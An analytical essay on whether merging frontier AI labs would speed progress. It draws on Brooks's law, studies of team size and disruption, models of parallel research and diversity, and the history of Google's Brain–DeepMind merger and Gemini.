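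Some software engineers think Brooks blamed team size for other failings. McConnell repeated Brooks's law for years before he stopped believing it. In *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999), he questions the schedules used to judge whether a project is late. In a survey he cites, business software projects overran their original schedules by 120% on average, so a project that misses its new deadline after hiring would probably have missed it anyway. Teams also tend to think they are almost finished when they are only halfway, which leaves newcomers plenty of time to become useful. He considers Brooks's month of training absurd for a project on which three people had worked for only two months.

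Bertrand Meyer criticises Brooks's law more harshly in *Communications of the ACM*. He accepts that thirty programmers can't do in a day what one does in a month, but thinks that in ordinary cases the law applies only to managers who add people without reorganising the work. He treats a good manager as practically by definition one to whom the law doesn't apply. That makes his claim hard to test, because he can blame any failure on a bad manager.

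These objections help the case for merging, because labs with years of work ahead are not late projects and their managers already run large organisations. But McConnell and Meyer were writing about new people who join an existing team and have to learn how it works. That team already has one codebase, one boss and one plan, whereas four merging labs have four of each, so somebody has to choose a common system before anyone can learn it. The staff of up to three labs then lose the tools they know best, and many of the staff have spent years competing with their new colleagues.

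In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (Brooks, 1995), Brooks recalls a similar pattern in about half a dozen attempts to move a project from one of a company's laboratories to another, all of which failed. Each new team had good documentation, some advanced designs and a few of the original staff, but effectively had to start over. Brooks blamed the break-up of a group that had learned to work together. Six cases from one person's memory are weak evidence, and a merger need not break up teams. But the cases suggest that a merged lab should either leave a project with the people who started it or close it. Google's merger of its Brain and DeepMind labs is a more direct test.

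If large organisations depend on good management, a merger also carries a risk that separate labs avoid. When four labs compete, the leading one is probably among the best run. The merged lab would have a single management, which might be no better than the average of the four.

### What the labs would have to reconcile

Some costs of a merger end once the labs are integrated, while others last as long as the merged lab does. Most differences between the labs would produce both kinds.

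| What differs between the labs | One-off cost | Permanent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Codebases | Choosing one, moving experiments to it and training its new users | More people changing the same code |
| Training infrastructure | Rebuilding the systems that run and monitor large training jobs | More teams stopped by each failure or upgrade |
| Chip types | Rewriting code that engineers tuned for one kind of chip | Maintaining several versions if the lab keeps several kinds |
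| Leadership | Settling who is in charge, and losing some of those who are not | More layers between a researcher and a decision |
| Research priorities | Deciding which overlapping projects to stop | More proposals competing for each final training run |
| Security rules | Vetting staff and agreeing who may see what | Approvals, and limits on sharing within the lab |

Managers can sometimes reduce one kind of coordination work by accepting more of another. For example, keeping all four codebases avoids a long migration, but staff then have to reimplement every useful finding three times before everyone can use it. AI agents may greatly reduce the work involved in either option.

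Security could reduce the gain from merging more than its place in the table suggests. A lab that holds four companies' secrets is a more attractive target for spies, so it would probably restrict access more tightly than the separate companies did. If people could see only their own team's results, the merger would lose its main benefit and still have its other drawbacks.

On Brooks's Operating System/360 project, every programmer received the full project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers work best when they see only how to use one another's code, not how it works inside. Brooks at first called this a recipe for disaster, but twenty years later he admitted that Parnas had been right. A merged lab could follow Parnas's advice and still share its findings, because researchers need to know that an idea worked and under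 what conditions, but they rarely need to read all the code behind it.

Brooks also came to favour giving small teams more power. A manager at Microsoft told him about teams of 30 to 40 people that set their own schedules and settled their own disputes, and a former head of IBM's software business said that delegation had improved both quality and productivity. Members of such teams gave Brooks a lower estimate of how much control their managers had given up. A merged lab could reduce its ongoing coordination work in the same way. But if each team chooses its own work, two teams may pick the same project, as the separate labs did. They could at least find out about each other more easily than rivals can.

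### How long integration takes to pay off

In Brooks's example, one experienced person trains two newcomers for a month. Suppose four labs of 1,000 people each merge and adopt one lab's systems. At Brooks's ratio, training the other 3,000 people would take 4,500 person-months of trainers' and trainees' time, or about 9% of the merged lab's working time in its first year. If the systems take six months to learn, training would take 56%. The true figure is probably lower, because people usually do some useful work while they learn.

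Whether a one-off cost of this size matters depends on the permanent cost. In the earlier example, four labs each make ten findings a year and can use 15, and they would make 40 if they merged without duplication or coordination costs. If coordination permanently takes 40% of that, they make 24 a year. If integration also takes half of everyone's time in the first year, they make only 12 that year. The merged lab then ends the year three findings short of the 15 that each separate lab could have used, and catches up four months later.

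With a permanent cost of 60%, the merged lab makes eight findings in the first year and 16 in each later year. It is seven findings behind after the first year and gains only one a year after that, so it needs another seven years to catch up. Access to the other labs' existing secrets would shorten the time needed to catch up in both cases. But for someone who wants to win a race in the next two years, the one-off costs matter almost as much as the permanent ones.

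### A plausible range for the coordination cost

The unadjusted results of Gote and colleagues, in which productivity per person is 24 to 38% lower in a team four times the size, are the best available starting point for estimating the permanent loss. These figures could be too high for a merged lab, because large open-source projects attract many casual contributors, who lower the average without taking up much of anyone's time, and because an AI lab can keep most of its teams on separate experiments. They could also be too low, since open-source volunteers don't wait for budget approvals, security checks or access to chips.

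A permanent coordination cost of 10 to 40% seems plausible, with 25% as a middle value, though these figures are judgements rather than measurements. The lower end would require a lab that leaves its teams largely alone and still gets them to share results. The upper end is more likely if all four staffs work on one codebase and one flagship model. In the example with 100 projects, a coordination cost of 32% would cancel the gain to the field as a whole, so coordination alone could plausibly cancel it. Cancelling the gain to a single lab would take a coordination cost of at least 45%, which is less likely.

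The returns exponent, λ, also includes some of the coordination loss. The unadjusted losses that Gote and colleagues found correspond to a λ of 0.66 to 0.80, and the adjusted ones to a λ of 0.48 to 0.64. Those values already reflect the time people spend coordinating. Someone who calculates the merged lab's pace with a λ taken from growing organisations, and then deducts another 25% for coordination, counts some of that time twice.

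## The case for keeping several independent labs

Even in a merged lab with no coordination costs, one leadership would decide which research directions get people and chips. Separate labs choose their directions independently, and the resulting variety may be worth more than the effort they duplicate.

A merger changes how many people can independently approve an idea. Supporters of independent labs often cite evidence that small teams do more original research, but that evidence is about the size of project teams, and it is weaker than its reputation.

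### Whether small teams open new directions

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to separate work that opens a new direction from work that extends an old one, which a count of citations can't do. They used the disruption index, a citation measure of whether later work cites a paper instead of its predecessors or together with them:

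D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one reference, and R the number that cite at least one reference but not the paper. Suppose six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both it and some of its references, and two cite only the references. Then D is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. The index runs from −1, when all these later papers cite both the paper and its references, to 1, when they all cite only the paper.

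The index fell steadily as teams grew. About 8.6% of single-author papers were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. Ten-author papers were more likely than average to be heavily cited, but mostly for developing ideas that were already prominent. Between teams of one and teams of 50, the average disruption ranking dropped by 70 percentiles for papers, 50 for software and 30 for patents.

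Wu and colleagues found that the same scientist's papers tend to be less disruptive when written with larger teams. Their regression covered the papers of 38 million authors, gave each author a separate baseline, and allowed for field and year. Most of the decline in disruption remained when they compared papers by the same person, so it can't be explained mainly by adventurous people preferring small teams. However, the regression doesn't rule out that scientists choose small teams for their strange ideas and larger ones for safer projects.

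The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. Engineering and computer science were the only consistent exceptions, possibly because the database covered journals and those fields publish mostly at conferences. This makes the result harder to apply to AI labs, although the software projects did show the usual decline.

### The dispute over the index

The index is sensitive to how many references a paper has. Suppose the paper in the example had also cited a famous textbook, and that one of the six papers that cited only the new paper also cited the textbook, as did 90 papers on other subjects. D would then be (5 − 3) ÷ 100, or 0.02, though the paper would be just as original.

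Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that longer reference lists distort comparisons of disruption over time. The average article in *Nature* had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams also grew over those decades, so large teams could look less disruptive only because they are more recent. When they controlled for the year and the numbers of references and citations in 7.8 million articles, the relationship between team size and disruption became slightly positive. Disruption rose by 0.09 standard deviations from two authors to 25, a difference they regard as noise.

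In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), one of the original researchers and two colleagues replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted only the citations from a paper's first five years. Small teams' work often takes longer to attract attention. They reproduced the positive relationship between team size and disruption with a five-year window, but it turned negative again once the window reached about ten years.

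Both sides had made defensible choices, so Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested every combination of them. This produced 320 versions of the analysis, which they ran on 108,322 papers, mostly in biology and medicine. In 69% of the versions, larger teams were significantly less disruptive. Leibel and Bornmann considered 60 versions most plausible, all of which compared each author's papers with one another, adjusted for citation counts and used citation windows of at least ten years. In 58 of those, larger teams were less disruptive, but only slightly. On average, a team of seven scored about 5% of a standard deviation below a team of two. The gap between a highly disruptive author and a typical one was six times as large.

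Missing data can also distort the results, because a paper whose reference list is missing from a database automatically gets the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, showed that such entries could account for a widely reported decline in disruption since the mid-twentieth century. Park, Leahey and Funk, who had reported the decline, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that it remains large when they apply the critics' own exclusions. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reports that the two sides published their latest versions in *Nature* on the same day in August 2026. Their dispute is about change over time. It affects findings about team size only if small teams' papers are more likely to lack references, which is plausible, since editorials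 and book reviews often have one author and cite little or nothing.

The newest challenge, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), examined 47 million papers and found that larger teams cite more references. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from those teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, then recalculated the disruption index. Disruption now rose with team size. They also proposed a new measure, which scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the scores. It rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. When a Nobel-winning paper is randomly paired with an ordinary one, the new measure ranks the winner higher 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original index.

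Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) answered the same month with a counterexample in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. In 1995 physicists produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter that exists only near absolute zero, from sodium atoms. Another group had just done it with rubidium, so the sodium paper, which also contributed to a Nobel Prize, extended a discovery more than it displaced one. The sodium paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new measure.

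This is because the new measure gives obscure references as much weight as famous ones. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, at most 100 later papers can cite both. The paper's score against that reference is therefore at least 0.8, even if the paper relied heavily on it. Most reference lists contain many obscure papers, which raise the average score. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the original index classes as developing earlier work, the new measure classes 106 as disruptive.

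The criticism of the new measure is persuasive, but it doesn't fully re-establish the original finding. Among papers with equally long reference lists, Lin, Yang and Wu found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce work that strongly develops existing ideas. A large team could also be more likely to produce disruptive work, so this result doesn't show that teams disrupt less. The two groups also disagree about whether the original index depends on the length of the reference list. Leibel and Bornmann's small negative effect is probably the best summary for now, but it is evidence about originality only if the index measures originality.

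### Teams and companies

Even the original, larger effect would be weak evidence against a merger. Wu and colleagues' finding is about how many people work on one project, and teams of one to ten people wrote 98% of the papers they studied. A company of 4,000 can put three people on a project as easily as a company of 1,000. If small teams are better at opening new directions, a merged lab should have many of them.

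More worrying for a merger, Wu and colleagues also found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers that acknowledged money from large government funding agencies. They suggest that reviewers may favour cautious proposals, that applicants may write cautious proposals because they expect this, or that a team may feel bound by the plan it promised to follow. A small team inside a large lab also has to win approval for its plans and account for them, so its size may not help much if someone else controls the budget.

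### Several attempts at one problem

The classic argument for running several projects at once comes from military research. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, asked how many competing projects the US Air Force should fund when it can't tell which design will work. Scherer recounts a simple example from Nelson's 1961 article in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011).

The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. A test flight then shows whether the design is good or poor. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes 20 more months, while finishing a poor one costs another $100 million and takes 50 more months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once, it finishes a good one as long as at least one is good.

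| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month is worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| 2 | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| 3 | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| 4 | $96 million | 44 months | $140 million |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because having a second often lets the Air Force avoid finishing a poor design. If saving time is worth a modest amount, three are best. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

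Scherer points out that Nelson left out an option in which the Air Force builds and tests one prototype, then starts another only if the first is poor. With up to three tries, this costs about $80 million, less than any plan in the table, but takes almost 66 months. Parallel attempts mainly save time, so they should appeal most to people who want to win a race.

Nelson thought parallel projects were most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, the best approach is very unclear, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Much AI research fits this description, since small experiments are cheap and it is hard to predict which changes will still help in a large model.

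The same reasoning applies to four labs working on one problem. If each has an independent 20% chance of solving it, all four fail with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. Suppose a merger combines the four attempts into two, each with twice the people and chips. Each would then need a 36% chance of success for the two to match the original four, because 0.64² is also 0.41.

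Whether doubling the resources raises the chance of success from 20% to 36% depends on the problem. We can model an attempt as failing with probability 0.8^(r^a), where r is its resources as a multiple of one original lab's. The exponent a is above 1 if extra resources become more useful as they accumulate, and below 1 if they become less useful.

| Attempts | Extra resources help less and less (a = 0.5) | Extra resources help in proportion (a = 1) | Extra resources help more and more (a = 1.5) |
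|---|---|---|---|
| 4, with one lab's resources each | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 2, with double resources | 47% | 59% | 72% |
| 1, with all the resources | 36% | 59% | 83% |

A problem belongs in the last column if small attempts are nearly hopeless, as when an idea only works in a very large model. Tuning a known method on small models probably belongs closer to the first column. The evidence that each extra researcher adds less to a group than the one before favours several attempts for most questions. But the few questions that need an enormous experiment could be the most important ones.

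Nelson's argument is a good reason to try several approaches at once but only a weak reason for several companies to do it, because a merged lab could still run separate attempts. The Air Force was a single customer, and most of Scherer's examples involve one organisation running many attempts. In 1934 DuPont made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon and took five of them further. The American atomic bomb project initially backed five ways to produce its nuclear material and took four into production. Scherer adds that parallel projects are more attractive when they can learn from one another as they go, which is easier inside one organisation than between secretive rivals.

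### How many people can say yes

Separate companies matter more when leaders disagree about what is worth trying. Suppose researchers at all four labs have the same unusual idea, which would work, and each lab's leadership has a 20% chance of approving it. If the leaders judge independently, the chance that at least one lab tries it is 59%. If the labs merge under a single leadership with the same 20% chance of approving it, the chance falls to 20%.

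Having several labs also makes it more likely that a bad idea gets funded. If each of the four leaderships has a 5% chance of approving a particular hopeless idea, the chance that at least one wastes money on it is 19%. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz described this trade-off in 1986, in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. A system in which any of several groups can approve a project accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a system with a single gatekeeper or several who must all approve.

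The tradeoff looks favourable for early AI research, because a bad idea wastes a few people's time and some small experiments, while a good one can improve every later model. It looks much worse for final training runs, where approving one bad idea can use up months of a lab's computing power.

A single leadership would still have one set of tastes, even if it lowered its standards to approve more unusual ideas. If its leaders believe that a whole class of methods is a dead end, a larger budget for speculative work will mostly go to other kinds of speculation.

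The atomic bomb project shows how easily a well-informed central authority can misjudge a research direction. Scherer notes that the ranking of methods for producing nuclear material changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but they proved too difficult, and the project cancelled its planned centrifuge plant in November 1942. Decades later, centrifuges became the preferred method for poorer countries. The cancellation may well have been right in wartime, since other methods did produce a bomb. But if the field had only one project, nobody would have been left working on the better long-term technology.

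### Dividing a community between approaches

Philosophers of science have studied how a research community should divide itself between approaches. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher pointed out that what is best for the community may differ from what each scientist would choose alone.

Suppose four labs can each pursue one of two methods. The favourite has a 50% chance of success if one lab works on it, 65% if three do and 68% if all four do. The long shot has a 30% chance if one lab works on it. Moving one lab from the favourite to the long shot raises the chance that at least one method works from 68% to about 76% (1 − 0.35 × 0.7). But if each lab picks the method more likely to work, all four choose the favourite.

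Kitcher suggested that ambition can fix this. If all four labs work on the favoured method, each has a 17% chance of winning the credit. A lab that switches to the other method has about a 20% chance, even if it gets only half the credit when both methods succeed. The lecture *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013) summarises the idea that scientists who seek fame sometimes do better science than those who seek only truth, and credits Michael Strevens with a similar point about the custom of rewarding whoever is first.

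A merged lab's director could make the same calculation and assign one team to the long shot, though the calculation is usually offered as an argument for competition. The director might even divide the work better, since competition doesn't guarantee the right division. In *The simple economics of research portfolios*, Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin note that the possible ways to attack a problem are often public knowledge, though less so in applied work. They argue that competing firms tend to choose projects that are too similar. A firm that tries something different also leaves its rivals with less competition, but it has no reason to consider that benefit to them.

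The director's advantage depends on knowing the odds. If the director gives the long shot a 2% chance and someone else gives it 30%, planning makes the division of labor worse. The director must also persuade good people to join the long shot when promotions go to those who work on the flagship model.

### When everyone sees the same results

The main benefit of a merger is that results spread faster. Zollman (2007) used a computer simulation to show that this can sometimes backfire. The simulated scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is in fact slightly better. In each round they use whichever method looks better, then revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

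A new method may do badly in early tests by chance. If all scientists see those results, they go back to the old method, stop gathering evidence about the new one, and never discover their mistake. If communication is patchy, some scientists miss the bad results and keep testing. Zollman found that less connected communities were more likely to reach the right answer eventually, but took longer.

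As a rough illustration, suppose four labs are considering a good method, and a small test of it fails 40% of the time. If one lab runs the test and all four trust the result, there is a 40% chance that they all drop the method. If each lab runs its own test before hearing from the others, that chance falls to 0.4^4, or under 3%.

Zollman's 2010 paper describes how researchers largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. The paper also shows that either poor communication or stubbornness can protect an idea, because scientists with strong prior opinions keep testing after a disappointing result. With both together, the community may never agree. Disagreement is useful when it is temporary but lasts long enough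 for each method to get a fair test.

*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the simulations with different settings. Poor communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and two methods of almost equal quality. In other conditions, well-connected communities did about as well or better, and were faster. The paper calls reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

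Frontier AI has some of the features that favour Zollman's result, since there are only a few labs and many improvements are small. But when two methods are nearly equal, settling on the worse one does little harm. The scientists in Zollman's model also never run a test just to learn from it. A merged lab that knows its small experiments fail 40% of the time can run four of them before it gives up on a method, and get the same protection as four isolated labs.

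### Copying in simulations and in experiments

David Lazer and Allan Friedman reached a similar conclusion to Zollman's in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). They simulated agents working on a complicated problem with many dead ends, which are solutions better than any small variation on them but still far from the best. Each agent copied a neighbour who had a better solution, or else tried a small change to its own solution. Well-connected groups improved faster at first but did worse in the long run, because everyone had copied the same fairly good solution before anyone found a better one.

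Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea on people in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012). They ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 players searched a map for the most valuable spot, and each player could see the results of a few others. The connections between players spread news quickly in some groups and slowly in others. The groups with fast communication did better, even though the most valuable spot was hard to find, which should have favoured slow communication.

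The results conflict partly because people don't copy as mechanically as Lazer and Friedman's agents. Players in the experiment chose when to copy and when to explore, and their choices changed with what they could see. The experiment is better evidence than the simulation about how people behave, but weaker evidence about what happens over several years, because each game lasted only 15 rounds and the simulated disadvantage of fast communication takes time to appear.

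None of this supports keeping labs apart merely to stop them from hearing about each other's results. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists several other ways a group can keep different solutions alive, including having people who are slow to change their habits. Variety also has a drawback, as Wu and O'Connor note in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2023), because a community that takes too long to agree on a successful theory loses the benefit of using it. The most attractive arrangement would combine the quick sharing of results that a merger brings with the freedom that separate labs have to draw their own conclusions from them.

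### What happens when a leader disappears

Leaders can discourage new directions without forbidding them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It covers everyone in those fields, not just the stars' co-authors, as the earlier study did.

After a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the star's field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published roughly 8% more there. Many of them came from outside the field, drew on different earlier research, and were unusually likely to write papers that became highly cited. The star's presence seems to have kept some researchers out of the field.

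There was little sign that the stars had personally blocked their rivals by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a recognised leader. They were also slower to enter a field that was tightly knit or where the star's former collaborators still held influential positions.

A merged AI lab could have the same effect on a larger scale. If one person becomes the recognised authority on training methods for the whole frontier, a researcher who thinks that person is wrong may not bother to propose an alternative. With separate labs, the same researcher could find a different boss. The comparison is limited because the outsiders in the study had their own posts and grants, so they were ready to enter the field. Their success also doesn't show that the field would have done better without the star from the start.

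### Where AI's main methods came from

The history of AI offers a rough test of whether independent labs find things that others have passed over.

| Method | Where it came from | What others were mostly doing |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer, the design behind modern language models (2017) | Google | Building language systems that read words one after another |
| Very large general-purpose models that predict the next word (2018–2020) | OpenAI | Training language models for particular tasks, or, at DeepMind, learning by trial and error in games |
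| Smaller models trained on much more text (2022) | DeepMind | Building ever larger models on about the same amount of text |
| Diffusion, the basis of many image generators (2015–2020) | Stanford and Berkeley | Training pairs of competing networks |
| Widely available reasoning models (2024) | OpenAI | Mostly improving models that answered at once |

OpenAI's bet on predicting the next word is the clearest case for separate labs. Google had invented the transformer and had far more money and chips, but OpenAI, a smaller company with different priorities, pushed next-word prediction furthest. If Google, DeepMind and OpenAI had shared one leadership in 2018, it might have chosen the same path, but it would have had several other reasonable uses for its chips.

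The 2022 result is more ambiguous. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published rules for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training text, and the rules strongly favoured bigger models. DeepMind, like other labs, favoured size when it built Gopher, a model of 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Its researchers then redid the analysis and found that size and text should grow together. Their next model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it performed better than Gopher with about the same computing power. Separate companies had made the same mistake for about two years because they could all read the same paper, much as in Zollman's simulation. People outside OpenAI corrected the mistake, though a second team inside OpenAI could have done so.

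The transformer is evidence that large companies can be original. Diffusion came from university research, which suggests that frontier labs aren't the only ones that matter, and a merger of those labs would leave universities as independent as before. The list is also biased by hindsight, because it contains directions that worked. Nobody has a list of the good ideas that every lab rejected, or of the bad ones that independent labs wasted years on.

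### How different the labs are now

Separate labs add variety only if they do different things, and in 2026 their main programmes look alike. All the leading labs build large language models based on the transformer or close relatives, train them on huge amounts of text and other data, and then use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning and their work as agents. They also compete on many of the same tests.

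The labs' resemblance to one another weakens the numerical case for independent attempts. Suppose that half the time the four labs share the same blind spot or the same good luck, so that they all succeed or all fail, and half the time their chances are independent. If each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 59% to 40%. Two labs with twice the resources each would then need only a 29% chance of success each to match the four, compared with 36% if all attempts were independent. If the labs always succeeded or failed together, four labs would have the same 20% chance of producing a success as one.

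Still, outsiders see a lab's products, which have to satisfy similar customers. The labs may differ more in their early research, where variety is most valuable. They also differ in their hardware and in what their leaders believe. DeepSeek, with fewer advanced chips than its American rivals, put unusual effort into designs that need less memory and computing power. Other labs could then study what it published.

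Some of the most distinctive research directions now come from new companies. Yann LeCun, who has long argued that language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that works on models of the physical world. Merging the four leading labs would not stop people from founding such companies. A government project that controlled most of the advanced chips might stop them, and that would harm independent exploration far more than merging four similar labs into one.

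### Rival teams inside one lab

A merged lab could try to keep the benefits of separate labs by protecting internal rivals. It could give four research directors their own staff and share of the chips, and let each approve projects without the others' consent. All four would see every result. If the directors judged as independently as the heads of separate labs do, an unusual idea would be as likely to be tried as before the merger, and the whole lab would learn from the result immediately.

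However, the chief executive appoints all four directors and can replace them. People who share a boss, a bonus scheme and a workplace are also likely to become more alike. When the flagship model falls behind a foreign rival's, the chips reserved for unpopular ideas will be the easiest to reassign. A separate company can continue without a competitor's permission, so its research doesn't depend on a merged lab's management keeping a promise to protect the budget.

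After a merger, researchers who lose an internal argument would also have fewer places to go. Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI, and all eight inventors of the transformer eventually left Google. Managers probably listen more carefully today because their researchers can leave for a comparable rival.

Protecting rivals would also give up part of the gain from merging, because four directors who choose freely will sometimes choose the same project. Rules requiring each team to do something different would reduce this duplication, but whoever enforced them would become the common decision-maker the arrangement was meant to avoid.

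Nobody has measured how much of AI's progress comes from directions that a single leadership would probably have rejected. If the share is 10 to 30%, and a merged lab is half as likely as the separate labs together to pursue such a direction, the field loses 5 to 15% of its research output. The halving comes from the example with partly similar labs, where the chance of a trial falls from 40% to 20%. A merged lab that really protected its internal rivals might lose almost nothing, so a range of zero to 15% seems reasonable, with the lower half more likely for labs as similar as today's. The loss would be very uneven, since a merged lab might miss nothing important in most years and then reject a method as useful as the transformer.

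## What happened when AI labs merged or gathered top researchers

Google's merger of Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 is the closest the industry has come to testing what happens when frontier labs combine. Google had owned both groups for nine years. Google Brain, which Jeff Dean had helped to found, was part of the company's research division in California. DeepMind was a London company that Google bought in 2014, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis still ran it at the time of the merger.

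### Two labs with one owner

DeepMind was famous for AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Alba and Love (2023) report in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in products. Brain's division had invented the transformer, which rival chatbots now used.

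DeepMind had more than 1,000 employees by then, but Google didn't publish a figure for Brain. Longterm Wiki's *Google DeepMind — Headcount*, which relies on Wikipedia, puts the merged lab at about 6,000 people in mid-2025. That figure includes later hires and teams that joined from elsewhere in Google.

In an early 2023 interview, included in the 94040 newsletter post *Google*, a former DeepMind researcher said the lab recruited academics who were still building their publication records. Promotions depended on first authorship, so people preferred speculative projects with two or three members. Until shortly before the researcher left, a project with 50 people was unheard of. Large language models need far bigger teams than that.

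The two groups built such models separately, and an episode from 2022 suggests they shared little. In late March, DeepMind published its Chinchilla result, which implied that the best use of training compute was about 20 tokens per parameter. About a week later, Brain's division announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. PaLM took over four times as much training compute as Chinchilla. If PaLM's designers had known of the result in time, they would probably have built a smaller model and trained it on more tokens. DeepMind may have made the discovery too late to help, but the two groups were clearly not working as one lab, despite years of common ownership.

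Dean eventually wrote a half-page memo calling the arrangement silly. He recalled in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that Google was splitting its best ideas and its compute among teams that "weren't really collaborating". Hassabis emphasises the compute, and told Fortune's editor that even Google didn't have enough for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

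Jon Victor and Amir Efrati first reported the joint project in The Information. Ynetnews' *AI wars* relays their account that the two groups set aside years of hostility, mostly over ethical oversight, to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4.

Pooling Google's compute was valuable because both groups drew on one company's supply of chips. If each group would otherwise have trained its own flagship model with half the available compute, a single model could have twice as much. If methods improve threefold a year, doubling the compute gives the same gain as about seven and a half months of better methods. The gain is substantial, but it comes from training one model instead of two, and Google could have had it by cancelling either project.

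### From merger to first model

Work on the joint model, Gemini, began before the formal merger. Oriol Vinyals, one of its technical leaders, dates the start to early 2023. The Decoder's *"Gemini": Google and Deepmind develop GPT-4 competition* reported that the work began after Google's chatbot, Bard, failed to keep up with ChatGPT, and that it was using tens of thousands of Google's own AI chips.

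On April 20, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the groups would become Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. Dean became Google's chief scientist and no longer managed large teams. In his message to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), Hassabis promised faster work and simpler decisions. He also set up a scientific board with members from both groups. Many of the staff were eight time zones apart, which Dean later said did not make collaboration easy.

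Google announced Gemini in December 2023 and released the largest version, Ultra, in February 2024, about ten months after the merger. Google reported that Ultra beat GPT-4 on most tests, but GPT-4 was almost eleven months old by then. The merged lab had roughly caught up with where OpenAI was when the project started.

The reorganisation continued for at least another year. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving the remaining model-building teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind, so that all the compute-intensive work would be in one place. The team behind the Gemini app followed in October, which Pichai expected to "improve feedback loops", according to Mobile World Live's *Google moves Gemini AI team to DeepMind*. In early 2025 the teams that ran Google's tools for AI developers moved too, as Neowin's *More teams are merging into Google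 DeepMind* reported.

Staff complaints about the merger became public fourteen months after it. Bloomberg interviewed about two dozen employees for *Google DeepMind Shifts From Research Lab to AI Product Factory* (2024), which Bloomberg Law carried. According to PYMNTS's summary, *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, some researchers resented guidelines that they felt management had forced on them, and two people described growing fatigue. Interviews with two dozen people out of thousands can't show how common these feelings were. But the complaint is about losing the freedom to choose projects, which supporters of independent labs would also expect to happen in a merger.

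Gemini 3 put Google ahead of every rival in November 2025, two and a half years after the merger, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency. Pichai had already said that the merger "helped accelerate our Gemini models", and outside accounts such as CMSWire's *How Google pulled off its stunning rapid fire AI turnaround* also credited the pooled teams and computing resources.

### How Google fell behind again

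The lead did not last. Google promised its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June 2026, missed that date and others, and never released it. In an interview for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), the head of the testing company Artificial Analysis said that by August Google's strongest available model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

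Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had put too little effort into coding. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat, while rivals were concentrating on models that write software and carry out long tasks. By the time Google noticed, the engineer said, months had passed and the question had become political.

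CTech's *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini* carries a similar account from Reuters. Two people familiar with Gemini's development said scarce compute and disagreements among its many leaders had left coding short of resources. Four said bureaucracy made Google slower than its rivals to release models. Google declined to comment on the claims.

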